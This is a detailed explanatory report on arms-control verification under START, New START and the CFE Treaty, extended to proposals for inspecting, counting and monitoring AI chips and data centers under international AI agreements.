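The United States used the same agency, OSIA, for all the new inspections. In May 1990 President George H. W. Bush told it to prepare for START, the CFE Treaty and several other agreements. *A Brief History of the On-Site Inspection Agency* (Willford 1997) records that its staff grew from 241 at the end of 1990 to 517 a year later. The agency also continued to rehearse, holding about 100 mock CFE inspections in the year before the real ones began. In 1992 it took over a program that helped defense companies protect secrets unrelated to the inspections from foreign inspectors, a problem Hercules had already faced at Magna.

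START's *Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities* kept the INF Treaty's notice periods for surprise inspections and eliminations, and usually its time limits for naming a site. According to the American government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities*, the negotiators also took the rules on inspectors' immunities almost word for word from the INF Treaty.

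START also changed some of the INF rules. Each side could list 400 inspectors and 300 resident monitors, up from 200 of each. A host could now reject an inspector only if that person faced criminal charges there, had a criminal conviction or had been expelled. It could still reject a resident monitor for any reason, because monitors stayed longer and moved more freely, which made them a greater espionage risk. A team on a short-notice inspection could go straight to a second site, whereas an INF team had to leave the country.

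Other parts of START had different origins. The exchange of telemetry, the data a missile transmits during a test flight, built on the 1979 SALT II treaty. Inspections to count warheads had no INF equivalent. The CFE Treaty began with baseline inspections, as the INF Treaty had. This is weak evidence of borrowing, since any treaty based on declared numbers needs an early check of them.

### Why limits are harder to check than a ban

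An SS-25, unlike an SS-20, was legal if the Soviet Union had declared it and stayed within START's limits. American officials worried that the Soviets might store undeclared SS-25s and later add them to the legal force. START therefore also limited each side to 250 non-deployed mobile missiles and 110 non-deployed mobile launchers.

The two sides gave each mobile missile a unique identifier, a serial number listed in a shared database, to tell declared missiles from undeclared ones. If a commander replaced one of a base's nine declared missiles with one from a secret stock, an inspector who only counted would still find nine, but the replacement's serial number would not be on the base's list. A cheater could copy a legal missile's number, but inspectors might then find the same number in two places.

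The numbers were useful only if each side knew where the missiles were supposed to be. The owner therefore had to announce a mobile missile's move at least 24 hours before it left and confirm its arrival within 48 hours, according to the Congressional Research Service. After a large exercise in which mobile missiles left their bases, the other side could inspect up to 40 percent of the bases involved to check that the same missiles had come back.

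Counting warheads was a separate problem because one missile could carry several. START assigned a number of warheads to each type of missile, and inspectors checked that a missile of that type carried no more than that number. The host could cover the front end to hide the design, as long as inspectors could still confirm that the missile was within the limit. If a type counted as carrying ten warheads and one missile carried four, the inspectors might learn only that it had no more than ten.

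Each side could make ten of these checks a year. If a share *p* of a large force carried extra warheads, and inspectors looked at one random missile each time, their chance of finding at least one violation in a year would have been

1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰.

The chance of finding a missile with extra warheads would be about 10 percent if one missile in a hundred had them, 65 percent if one in ten did, and 94 percent if one in four did. Like the canister openings at Votkinsk, the checks were much better at deterring large-scale cheating than at finding a single illegal missile.

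### START's twelve types of inspection

Besides portal monitoring, START provided for 12 kinds of inspection. About half had a recognizable INF predecessor.

| START inspection | Purpose | Limit | Nearest INF equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Check the first declaration | Once per site | Baseline inspection |
| Data update | Check later declarations | 15 a year, shared with suspect-site inspections | Short-notice inspection |
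| New facility | Check a newly declared site | Within 60 days of notice | None |
| Suspect site | Check for secret assembly of mobile missiles | Part of the 15 above | None |
| Re-entry vehicle | Check that a missile carries no more warheads than its type allows | 10 a year | None |
| Post-exercise | Check that mobile missiles have returned | Up to 40 percent of the bases involved | None |
| Conversion or elimination | Check that weapons were destroyed or altered correctly | As needed | Elimination inspection |
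| Close-out | Check that a site has closed | Within 60 days of notice | Close-out inspection |
| Formerly declared facility | Check that a closed site stays closed | 3 a year | Short-notice inspection of a closed site |
| Technical exhibition | Measure an example of each missile and mobile launcher | One for each type or version | Measurement of sample missiles in 1988 |
| Distinguishability exhibition | Learn to tell different kinds of bomber and cruise missile apart | One for each type or version | None |
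| Baseline exhibition | Check bombers declared as non-nuclear, for training or retired from that role | During the baseline period | None |

The suspect-site inspections were much narrower than the "anywhere, anytime" visits the United States had demanded in March 1987. Inspectors could go only to plants on a list that both sides had agreed to in advance, and they were looking for secret assembly of mobile missiles or their first stages. Like inspectors under the INF Treaty, they could not search an unlisted warehouse for a hidden missile.

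START took effect only in December 1994, because the Soviet Union broke up and four of its successors had to ratify the treaty. American teams carried out 73 baseline inspections between March and June 1995, and teams from the former Soviet states carried out 36 in the United States. According to Willford, the two sides postponed only one inspection, at a site near the fighting in Chechnya.

### Closed containers at Bershet'

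Some START procedures were awkward in practice. At Bershet', a Russian elimination site, inspectors found the first stages of SS-25s in closed transport containers. They had the right to view and measure the contents of any container big enough to hold a stage, and if it stayed shut, they might record an ambiguity in their report. But opening a container with a rocket stage inside was presumably slow and possibly risky.

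The two sides dealt with this in June 2006 in the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission, START's counterpart to the Special Verification Commission. The U.S. government's *Closing Plenary Statement Regarding Closed Containers at Bershet'* (2006) sets out the procedure:

- Russia gave the Americans photographs of each type of container.
- Before shipping a stage, Russian workers put the original missile's serial number on the outside of its container.
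- At the start of an inspection, the escort handed over a list of the containers and their numbers.
- The inspectors compared each container with the photographs and recorded its number.
- If everything matched, they did not report an ambiguity just because the container was closed.

A serial number painted on a container did not prove that the stage was inside, but the United States kept its right to look, so Russian officials could not be sure that an empty container would stay closed. The arrangement saved both sides work without amending the treaty.

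### Portal monitoring at three plants

START allowed monitors at plants that assembled mobile long-range missiles. At Votkinsk, the American team added START monitoring to its INF duties in January 1995. Its purpose changed because it now had to count SS-25s as well as rule out hidden SS-20s.

START did not allow X-ray imaging, according to *Continuous Portal Monitoring under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START)*, a fact sheet by the Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA), which had absorbed OSIA. The monitors measured each canister, inspected it by eye and recorded the missile's serial number. They probably had less need for an image like CargoScan's because every mobile missile that left the plant now counted toward a limit.

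Inspectors could use a serial number recorded at the gate in a later inspection. Watching America's *"Bulava" Was Left Unsupervised* (2009), a translation of a Russian article, describes how Americans could note the number of a new Topol-M missile at Votkinsk and then announce an inspection of the unit that was supposed to have it.

The second plant was at Pavlohrad in Ukraine, which had assembled the SS-24, a long-range missile that could travel by rail. OSIA had to start from nothing there and flew in more than 140,000 pounds of equipment and supplies. Ukraine had declared in 1992 that production was over, and argued that the treaty required monitoring to end by 31 May 1995. The United States believed it was entitled to a year of monitoring after production stopped, and that it could begin that year when START took effect. President Bill Clinton settled the dispute by agreeing to Ukraine's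 date in exchange for periodic suspect-site inspections, so monitoring lasted less than five months.

The third plant was in Promontory, Utah, where Thiokol assembled the Peacekeeper (or MX), an American missile with ten warheads. The United States kept its Peacekeepers in fixed silos but agreed to treat them as mobile, so that the Soviet Union would have an American plant to monitor in return for American monitoring at Votkinsk.

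Russia probably never used this right. DTRA describes Promontory as the place where monitoring "was to be located" and says Russia's right to establish it ended on 27 April 2001, a year after the United States announced that production had stopped. The Congressional Research Service writes that Russia withdrew its presence when Peacekeeper production ended, but it may mean the INF monitors at Magna, also in Utah, who left about a month after the right expired.

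### Why the Americans left Votkinsk

Legally, the monitors had to leave because START expired on 5 December 2009 and no other agreement allowed them to stay. AFP's *US, Russia uphold 'spirit' of expiring nuclear pact* (2009) reports that the last 20 left the day before. It is harder to establish who gave up the right to keep them there.

The Washington Times (2009) reported that Obama administration officials blamed a deal they had inherited from George W. Bush. Paula DeSutter, who had overseen verification under Bush, replied that she had only sent Moscow a proposal in November 2008. She confirmed that it left out monitoring at Votkinsk, because the proposed treaty would have limited warheads and not missiles, so the United States would not have needed to count every missile Russia built. She added that nothing had stopped Obama's negotiators from restoring the monitoring.

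Arms control researcher Jeffrey Lewis found this last point astonishing in Arms Control Wonk's *Revisiting Votkinsk* (2009). He had reason to, because Russia was unlikely to give up a concession it had already been offered. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* records that the United States tried to restore the monitoring and Russia refused. RIA Novosti's *Russia opposes monitoring of missile plants under new deal with U.S.* (2009) confirms Russia's opposition.

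Russia objected that continued monitoring would be one-sided, because it was still building mobile missiles and the United States was not building any long-range missiles. In 1987 and 1991 the United States could offer one of its own plants in exchange, but by 2009 it had no comparable plant left. This imbalance was probably the main reason the monitoring ended, though the Bush proposal made it easier for Russia to refuse.

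Some Americans also thought the monitoring had served its purpose. Linton Brooks, who had negotiated START, recalled that the monitoring dated from a time when the United States feared large numbers of spare missiles and launchers. In remarks quoted by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, he said that fear had "proven not to be a genuine worry."

### What New START put in its place

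Under New START, Russia had to give at least 48 hours' notice before a missile left the plant, so the United States had time to point a satellite at it. The two sides also extended serial numbers from mobile missiles to every long-range missile and bomber covered by the treaty. Inspectors could read the numbers at bases and depots and compare them with the database.

New START had only two types of short-notice inspection. Type One inspections, up to ten a year, took place at bases for missiles, submarines and bombers. Type Two inspections, up to eight a year, covered places such as depots, repair sites and test ranges. The total of 18 was below START's 28, but a Type One inspection combined a check of the base's data with a count of the warheads on one missile. START had treated these as two inspections, so counting each Type One inspection twice also gives 28.

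Russia also had fewer sites to inspect, 34 compared with 60 under START, so the annual quota rose slightly, from 0.47 inspections per site to 0.53, even without counting any visit twice.

Warhead checks were more informative under New START than before. The treaty counted the warheads actually on each missile, and the host had to cover each warhead separately so that inspectors could count them.

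Russia gained the most from the simpler rules. It no longer had foreign monitors at its main missile plant, and it did not have to announce exercises by its mobile missiles or admit inspectors after them. It also had to share less telemetry. START had required both sides to share data from nearly all their missile tests, which Russia considered unfair because it was testing new missiles and the United States mostly old ones. New START required each side to share data from the same number of launches, up to five a year.

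The United States could no longer count new Russian mobile missiles itself and depended on Russia to report them and give each a unique number. A Republican Senate aide warned in The Washington Times that Russia "could deploy hundreds of missiles." This was unlikely at the time, because the Congressional Research Service put Russian production at six or seven missiles a year. At that rate, a secret force of 100 would have taken the entire output of about 15 years. Russia could have built missiles faster, but American intelligence would have had a chance to notice.

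The critics had a better argument about what would happen if relations got worse, because everything that replaced the monitors at Votkinsk required Russia to keep sending notices and admitting inspectors to its bases.

### The end of New START

New START's inspections worked well at first. In the treaty's first 11 months the United States carried out 16 and Russia 17, and the two countries exchanged more than 1,700 notices. By January 2023 Russia was refusing American inspections, and the State Department announced that Russia was not complying with the treaty. President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation on 21 February, according to NTI's *Treaty between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*.

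New START expired in February 2026 without a replacement. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to avoid drastic steps for six months while the two governments talked. The talks seem to have made no progress. In August, the Russian business newspaper Kommersant reported in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) that Washington had shown no interest in a Russian offer to keep the main limits and that the two countries were not discussing the subject.

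The United States wants a new agreement that includes China. According to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026), China has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia are each believed to have more than 5,000, so China has less reason to accept limits. On 19 November 2026 the three presidents met in Shenzhen and agreed to talks on reducing nuclear risks. Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that their joint statement contained no steps toward limits.

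As of December 2026, neither the United States nor Russia has a treaty right to inspect the other's nuclear forces. New agreements with independent verification had become rare long before New START expired. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Tefera, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) counted 17 in the 1990s and none in the 2000s.

### Inspections among thirty countries

The CFE Treaty set ceilings on tanks, armored combat vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains. Its membership grew from 22 countries to 30 after the Soviet Union and Czechoslovakia broke up.

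Because the treaty had so many members, a country could have faced inspections from all the others at once. The treaty therefore limited how many inspections each country had to accept. The limit was a percentage of the country's "objects of verification," which were mainly military units and depots holding the weapons the treaty restricted. Other countries had to share this allowance, so an American visit to a Russian tank regiment could use up a place that Germany or France wanted, and NATO members had to coordinate their plans.

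Willford reports that NATO countries made 246 inspections in Eastern Europe during a 120-day period that ended in March 1996. The United States led 38 of them, or about 15 percent. American inspectors took part in more than those 38, because OSIA also lent over 60 people to teams led by other countries. Teams became more mixed as the old alliances lost their meaning, and in September 1994 Russians joined an American-led inspection in Romania.

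CFE Treaty inspectors had some freedoms that INF inspectors lacked. According to *Provisions of the Protocol on Inspection*, a British legal summary of the rules, they could take photographs and video themselves instead of asking an escort. But the host could shroud sensitive equipment, and inspectors needed its permission to photograph sensitive points.

The treaty also allowed challenge inspections, in which a team named an area to search instead of a declared site. This came closer to the original American demand for the INF Treaty than anything in START. But the host could refuse if it offered other assurances that the area held no weapons limited by the treaty. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* contains a 1991 declaration in which Germany limited such searches outside military sites. Germany would not admit inspectors to living quarters there,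 and would admit them to other premises only during business hours.

*Declared Site Access*, part of OSIA's history of the treaty, describes a dispute in which Russian officers defined a declared site more narrowly than the Americans did. Lieutenant Colonel Jan Karcz of OSIA told his Russian counterpart that the inspectors decided whether to record an ambiguity and that the escorts could then add a response. INF reports had worked in much the same way.

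The CFE Treaty had no portal monitoring, probably for two main reasons. Monitoring the gates of many factories in many countries would have been expensive, and it would have revealed little about whether a country was over its limit. The treaty limited how many tanks a country kept in Europe, not how many it built, and members could replace old tanks with new ones. Monitors at European factories would also have missed tanks from plants in the United States or east of the Urals, which lay outside the treaty area.

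The CFE Treaty led to the removal of more than 72,000 pieces of military equipment, according to the Arms Control Association, but it has since largely collapsed. Meduza's *NATO condemns Russia's withdrawal from Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (2023) reports that Russia suspended its participation in 2007 and fully withdrew on 7 November 2023. NATO members and Georgia then suspended the treaty, and Belarus did the same in June 2024. France said it chose suspension over withdrawal so that the treaty might one day resume. Russia is the only country that has formally left.

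### The four treaties compared

| | INF Treaty | START | New START | CFE Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | United States and Soviet Union, later its successors | United States, Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan | United States and Russia | 30 countries at its height |
| Main rule | Ban on a class of missiles | Limits on long-range nuclear weapons | Lower limits on long-range nuclear weapons | Ceilings on five kinds of conventional weapon |
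| Yearly short-notice inspections | 20, then 15, then 10 | 28, plus visits after exercises | 18 | A percentage of each country's units and depots |
| Inspections beyond ordinary declared sites | None | Listed suspect sites | None | Challenge inspections, which the host could refuse |
| Warhead counts | None | Check against a maximum for each missile type | Actual number on a chosen missile | Not applicable |
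| Serial numbers to track weapons | No | Mobile missiles | All missiles and bombers under the treaty | Not a central part of the system |
| Portal monitoring | Votkinsk and Magna | Votkinsk and briefly Pavlohrad, with a right at Promontory | None, but 48 hours' notice of missiles leaving a plant | None |
| Status in December 2026 | Inspections ended in 2001, and the United States withdrew in 2019 | Expired in 2009 | Expired in February 2026 | Russia has withdrawn, and NATO members have suspended it |

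## Counting and guarding AI chips with inspections of this kind

Several groups of researchers have proposed international agreements to limit dangerous AI development, and most of them would send inspectors to count and watch the computer chips that AI depends on. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight such proposals, seven of which include on-site inspectors. Some of the proposals cite the INF Treaty and START as precedents. Each of the INF inspectors' tasks would have a counterpart for chips, but some would be much harder, mainly because chips are much smaller than missiles.

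### Why agreements start with hardware

An AI chip is a processor specialized for training or running AI models. Training means adjusting a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, until it performs well. This takes so many calculations that companies keep thousands of chips together in data centers, buildings with the power, cooling and fast cables to run them. Researchers often measure a collection of chips in H100-equivalents, the number of NVIDIA H100 chips that could do as many calculations per second.

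Anyone can copy model weights or a training method onto a disk, and an inspector would have little hope of finding every copy. Chips are easier to track because they are physical, expensive and hard to make. NVIDIA designs the vast majority of AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them. Choosing to count chips would resemble the INF negotiators' decision to have inspectors count missiles rather than warheads.

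However, the two countries destroyed only 2,692 missiles under the INF Treaty, while Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Private companies own most of these chips and use them for lawful purposes. An H100 sold as a plug-in card has a volume of about one liter.

### The 2025 draft agreement

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full treaty, with comments on each article, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) a threat to human survival. They acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement.

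Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations and required approval for those of more than 10²². To enforce these limits, each country would have to put every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents into a facility declared to the coalition's technical body. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals.

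The number 16 comes from the training limits. Running at half their theoretical speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² calculations and two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with a cluster just under the limit could therefore train a small model without permission but would need years to train a banned one.

An owner might try to avoid the rule by splitting a large cluster into several small ones. The draft therefore counts chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, connected by fast cables, or working together on the same task. Missile bases posed no such problem, because missiles at separate bases did not combine into a larger missile.

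| Task | INF Treaty | 2025 draft agreement |
|---|---|---|
| First declaration | Data memorandum, complete before signing | Register of clusters within 120 days of entry into force |
| Updates | Every six months | Every 90 days |
| Permanent monitoring | At the gate of one plant in each country | Inside every declared facility |
| Destruction | By listed methods, usually with inspectors present | Under supervision, by methods left to an annex |
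| Visits at short notice | 20 a year at first, to declared sites | Up to 20 a year in each country, to suspected sites |

### Declaring sites

The Soviet armed forces already knew where their missiles were when they drew up their declaration. A government declaring AI chips would first have to find those owned by companies, universities and individuals. Scher and colleagues suggest the government could require owners to report their clusters, compare the reports with sales records, interview technicians who build data centers, and offer to buy chips from people who would rather sell than register.

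Large data centers could stay in place and keep their present owners. Clusters of fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents would move into shared facilities, where their owners could still use them remotely, much as cloud customers do now. Consolidation would give inspectors fewer places to visit. The draft also suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any cluster from an airport with international flights within 12 hours, close to the nine hours INF hosts had to deliver a team.

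The timetable seems too optimistic. Article V of the draft gives countries 120 days to locate, inventory and consolidate every cluster above the limit. But the timeline in an appendix has authorities monitoring clusters of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those of more than 1,000 by day 10, those of more than 100 by day 100, and those of between 16 and 100 within two years. Many countries would therefore submit a first register that they knew, or should have known, was incomplete.

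An incomplete register would make later discoveries hard to interpret. The 12 corrections to the INF data in May 1988 came before any inspection and were probably clerical errors. If, a year after an AI agreement took effect, inspectors found an undeclared cluster of 50 chips, they would have to decide whether a government had hidden it or had failed to find it. A staged deadline, which Scher and colleagues mention as an alternative, would at least match the legal duty to what authorities could do. They warn that it would also give states more opportunity to hide chips.

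### The first count

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a way to count chips with existing technology. Each country reports which data centers house its AI chips and how many each one holds. Inspectors then visit, count the chips, and use unique identifiers to check that a random sample of the expected chips is present. A central registry records who owns each chip and where it is.

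*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a similar visit. The paper is about American export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips to China and some other places, but the procedure resembles an INF inspection. Before the visit, the company supplies a list of serial numbers, a map of the racks, shipping records and the names of the people who will accompany the inspectors. The inspectors check a random sample of serial numbers, photograph the equipment and write a report listing any discrepancies.

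Inspectors would need to sample chips because a full count would take too long. A data center with 100,000 chips in eight-chip servers has 12,500 servers. Ten inspectors working without a break for 24 hours, the limits for an INF baseline inspection, would have little more than a minute for each server. A random check of 300 chips would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one dummy if 1 percent of the chips were dummies, but less than a 5 percent chance if only 16 chips were dummies.

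Serial numbers are also easy to fake. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men affiliated with Super Micro, a company that builds servers, with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, as Avellar and Grunewald describe it, the smugglers shipped the real servers to China, then set up non-working copies and put manufacturers' labels and serial-number stickers on them. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection.

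INF baseline inspections had the same weakness, because inspectors accepted the host's word about what was in a sealed canister. Chip inspectors could check more by turning the equipment on. Many advanced chips contain a secret cryptographic key, and an inspector can send such a chip a challenge that only a device with the right key can answer. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using serial numbers for a quick check and this test for confirmation. Scher and Thiergart caution that existing chips are probably not secure against the most capable governments. A government that extracted a key could make another device respond in the chip's place.

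After the count, inspectors could seal the racks so that they could later tell whether anyone had opened them. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) calls the seals that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses on nuclear material the most significant precedent for detailed inspection of hardware. Seals would save inspectors from repeating the whole count on each visit, but technicians would have to break them whenever a chip failed.

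### What the INF inspectors could open

Scher and colleagues cite portal monitoring under the INF Treaty as a precedent for watching both chip factories and data centers. They write that the treaty let inspectors weigh and scan departing vehicles but did not allow them "inside the trucks or the sites themselves." American inspectors could not enter the plant at Votkinsk, but the paper is wrong that they were not allowed inside the trucks.

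Under Section IX of the Inspection Protocol, inspectors at Votkinsk could look inside vehicles large enough to hold a banned missile and have eight canisters opened each year. The draft's commentary also places these rules in Section VII of the protocol, which covers baseline, close-out and short-notice inspections.

The INF Treaty is therefore a better precedent for a chip gate than Scher and colleagues suggest, because inspectors at such a gate would have to open things. It offers no precedent for stationing inspectors permanently inside a working plant, which the draft also requires. The draft has stronger examples for that. The IAEA operates more than 1,400 surveillance cameras worldwide, and the US nuclear regulator keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial power plant.

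### A gate for a data center

Scher and Thiergart propose that both sides jointly monitor the perimeter and exits of data centers, with everything that enters or leaves passing through a few portals. They cite START's rules for continuous monitoring as a model and estimate that countries could set up such a system in less than two years. They think data centers' existing fences and cameras would probably be enough if both sides could monitor them. More cameras inside would show whether anyone was removing, adding or altering chips.

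The monitors would have a different purpose from those at Votkinsk, who were looking for a banned missile that the plant might have made. Chips in a declared data center are legal, and the danger is that someone will take them to a secret one. The gate would keep the first count up to date:

chips inside now = chips first counted + chips brought in − chips taken out.

If a later count were lower than this, chips would have left without the monitors' knowledge. The monitors at Votkinsk could not make this calculation because they never learned how many missiles were inside the plant.

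Size is the main obstacle. At Magna, from December 1989, the Soviets could stop a load for measurement only if it could hold a rocket stage 3.25 meters long and 1.02 meters in diameter. A cylinder of that size has a volume of

π × (0.51 m)² × 3.25 m ≈ 2.7 cubic meters.

NVIDIA's DGX H100, a server with eight H100 chips, measures about 0.90 by 0.48 by 0.36 meters, or roughly 0.15 cubic meters. By volume alone, about 17 of these servers would fit in the cylinder. A smuggler would use a rectangular crate, though. A crate 3.2 meters long, 1 meter wide and 1 meter high would have been slightly too small for the rocket stage, so the inspectors at Magna would have had to let it go. It could hold 12 servers, packed three long, two wide and two high, with room for padding. Those servers contain 96 chips, six times as many as the largest cluster that the draft would leave unmonitored.

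Someone could take far more chips by removing them from their servers. A couple of dozen H100 cards, also enough to exceed the draft's limit, would fit in a carry-on suitcase. Lowering the size threshold would not solve the problem, because a threshold low enough to cover the suitcase would also cover toolboxes, lunch bags and every delivery of spare parts.

A gate for chips would therefore have to identify objects instead of measuring them, and would probably need at least four things:

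- Scanners like those at an airport for all people, bags and vehicles, with inspectors from the other side watching the screens.
- A rule that no chip leaves unless its owner has declared its serial number and destination and the inspectors have checked it.
- Cameras on the racks, so that nobody can replace a working server with a dummy and wait for a chance to remove the original.
- Repeated random counts inside, to catch what the scanners miss.

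The number of chips legally leaving data centers should at least be manageable. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 NVIDIA chips at an American supercomputing center, where technicians replaced about 0.45 percent of them each year. At that rate, a data center with 100,000 chips would replace about 450 a year, or about nine a week, and inspectors could examine every one. Owners also replace whole generations of chips every few years, but they could schedule those shipments in advance. The draft requires 14 days' notice of any transfer, approval from the technical body and a chance for inspectors to watch. START required only 24 hours' notice before a mobile missile moved.

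The scanners would be more intrusive than anything at Magna, where most vehicles needed only a visual check. Foreign inspectors would check the belongings of private employees every day, and images of servers and network equipment could reveal commercial secrets. Soviet officials had similar worries about CargoScan's X-rays of the SS-25.

### Gates at chip factories

New chips would be easier to track from the factory than from the data center. According to Scher and Thiergart, fewer than 20 plants make cutting-edge AI chips, so inspectors would have few sites to monitor. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) proposes using the INF method of perimeter and portal monitoring at these plants. Inspectors would look for undeclared outgoing shipments of chips and undeclared incoming chip-making machines. They would also check each plant's purchases. If a plant reported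 making 10,000 chips but had bought materials for 20,000, its operator would have to explain the difference.

Monitoring a single gate would not be enough for chips. Votkinsk sent out finished missiles, but a chip leaves the factory unfinished and could be diverted at any of the other companies that attach its memory, package it, test it and install it in a server. Scher and colleagues propose that inspectors follow chips from fabrication until installation in a declared facility, and that production halt at any plant where this is impossible. The same factories make chips for phones and other products, but inspectors can recognize an AI chip by its large amount of fast memory, at least once that memory is attached.

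Factory monitors could not account for chips made before they arrived, just as the monitors at Votkinsk could not account for earlier SS-20s.

### Destroying surplus chips

Under the draft, a broken or surplus chip still counts as a working one until the technical body certifies its destruction. Owners may not destroy chips without supervision or sell their parts without permission. This is stricter than the INF Treaty, which let owners keep the guidance parts and nuclear devices from their missiles.

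Without this rule, a country could write off working chips as broken and send them to a secret data center. If a country had a million AI chips and 0.45 percent failed each year, it could report 4,500 failures a year without arousing suspicion. That many chips would be enough for about 280 clusters of 16 or one cluster of 4,500.

Shredding a chip is much easier than burning out a rocket motor, so inspectors would have more trouble confirming that the object in the shredder was the chip on the register. INF inspectors could weigh a rocket stage to check that it contained fuel. Chip inspectors could send a surplus chip a cryptographic challenge before it was shredded, but a chip that had really failed might not be able to respond. Inspectors would have to examine failed chips and their labels for signs of a swap, and might want to send a few to a laboratory.

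Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could pay a reduced price for broken chips, which would give owners a reason to hand them in. They leave the method of destruction to an annex. INF negotiators settled such details before signing because the method of destruction determined whether the remains were usable.

### Visits at short notice

The draft allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, the same number of short-notice inspections that the INF Treaty allowed in each of its first three years. Its commentary says the INF Treaty had "challenge-like inspections," which is misleading because American inspectors could visit only sites the Soviet Union had declared. The draft would allow visits to undeclared sites if there was credible information about dangerous activity there, which is closer to what the United States demanded in March 1987 and then gave up.

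Under the draft agreement, all members of the Executive Council must approve a challenge inspection. The first members are the United States and China, the countries that matter most, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory. A refusal would look suspicious, but the Soviet Union could also refuse to let inspectors see undeclared sites, and American officials learned little from that.

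The timing would also help a cheater. The host must grant access within 24 hours of the council's decision, and until then the other side may watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave. But a council member would know about the request before the vote, when nobody was yet guarding the exits, and workers could empty a small room of chips in an afternoon. Under the INF Treaty, a host had at most an hour after the time set for naming a site to stop treaty items from leaving it.

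Frequent visits to declared data centers would cause fewer political problems, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), which rates physical inspection as usable now, notes that it is labor-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

Avellar and Grunewald propose a cheaper check in which inspectors never visit the building. The US government would choose serial numbers at random and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby American embassy or consulate. An owner who had already sold them to a smuggler would probably miss the deadline. Like the canister openings at Votkinsk, this could deter cheating because nobody would know in advance which items the inspectors would choose. The check works best against smuggling across borders. A government hiding chips in its own country could take the requested chips out of a secret data center and deliver them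 on time.

Chips might also help verify their own location. A server at a known location sends a chip a message and times the reply. Since signals cannot travel faster than light, a reply that arrives within one thousandth of a second must come from a chip within 150 kilometers of the server. NVIDIA is developing software that uses this principle. In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved the Chip Security Act, which would require exported AI chips to have some form of location verification.

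Avellar and Grunewald describe several ways to defeat the timing method. An owner can delay the replies to make a chip's location less certain, use unusually fast cables to mislead a system that assumes ordinary internet speeds, or take over one of the servers that sends the messages. The method also gives no information about chips in storage or disconnected from the internet. It can confirm where a cooperative owner's chips are, but a chip in a secret data center would not reply.

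### Looking for undeclared data centers

A large undeclared data center would be easier to find by satellite than a missile in a shed, because it uses a lot of electricity and has to get rid of the heat. Small data centers are much harder to find. The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's estimates of power and cooling with the training times that Scher and colleagues calculated.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment visible outside | Time to exceed the draft's limit of 10²⁴ calculations |
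|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 100 megawatts | Very large cooling plant | 3 hours |
| 10,000 | About 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or chillers unusual for a building of that size | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | About 1 megawatt | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | 12 days |
| 100 | About 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 4 months |
| 16 | Less than 0.02 megawatts | Probably nothing distinctive | 2 years |

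Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find data centers of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more if nobody is trying to hide them. Their main evidence comes from a program by Joshua Clymer that identifies data centers in satellite pictures. It found every one above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones in its sample. Four is a small sample, and intelligence agencies may do better than a public program. But a cluster of 1,000 chips, which might look like the back of a hotel, could still complete a banned training run in less than two weeks.

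Electricity records have the same weakness. A data center uses a steady amount of power day and night, while most offices use less after dark. A steady load of 10 megawatts would stand out to a power company, though it could also belong to a paper mill or a cryptocurrency mine. A load of 0.1 megawatts would be hard to pick out among those of millions of ordinary business customers. Inspectors would also need records from the local power company, and a government hiding a data center could falsify them.

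A state might try to hide a larger site by building it somewhere unusual. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a secret underwater data center with 100,000 H100-equivalents is technically possible but would be a hard way to cheat, because satellites would probably detect the construction and repairs would be difficult. Mines and other underground spaces would be easier to maintain, and an ordinary industrial building would be easiest to set up because trucks and workers already come and go. Scher and colleagues suggest visiting aluminum smelters, which use enough electricity to disguise a very large data center.

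Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, but they think a site at the upper end of that range would be hard to hide. That seems right, given the power lines, construction crews and deliveries it would need.

### Sales records and smuggled chips

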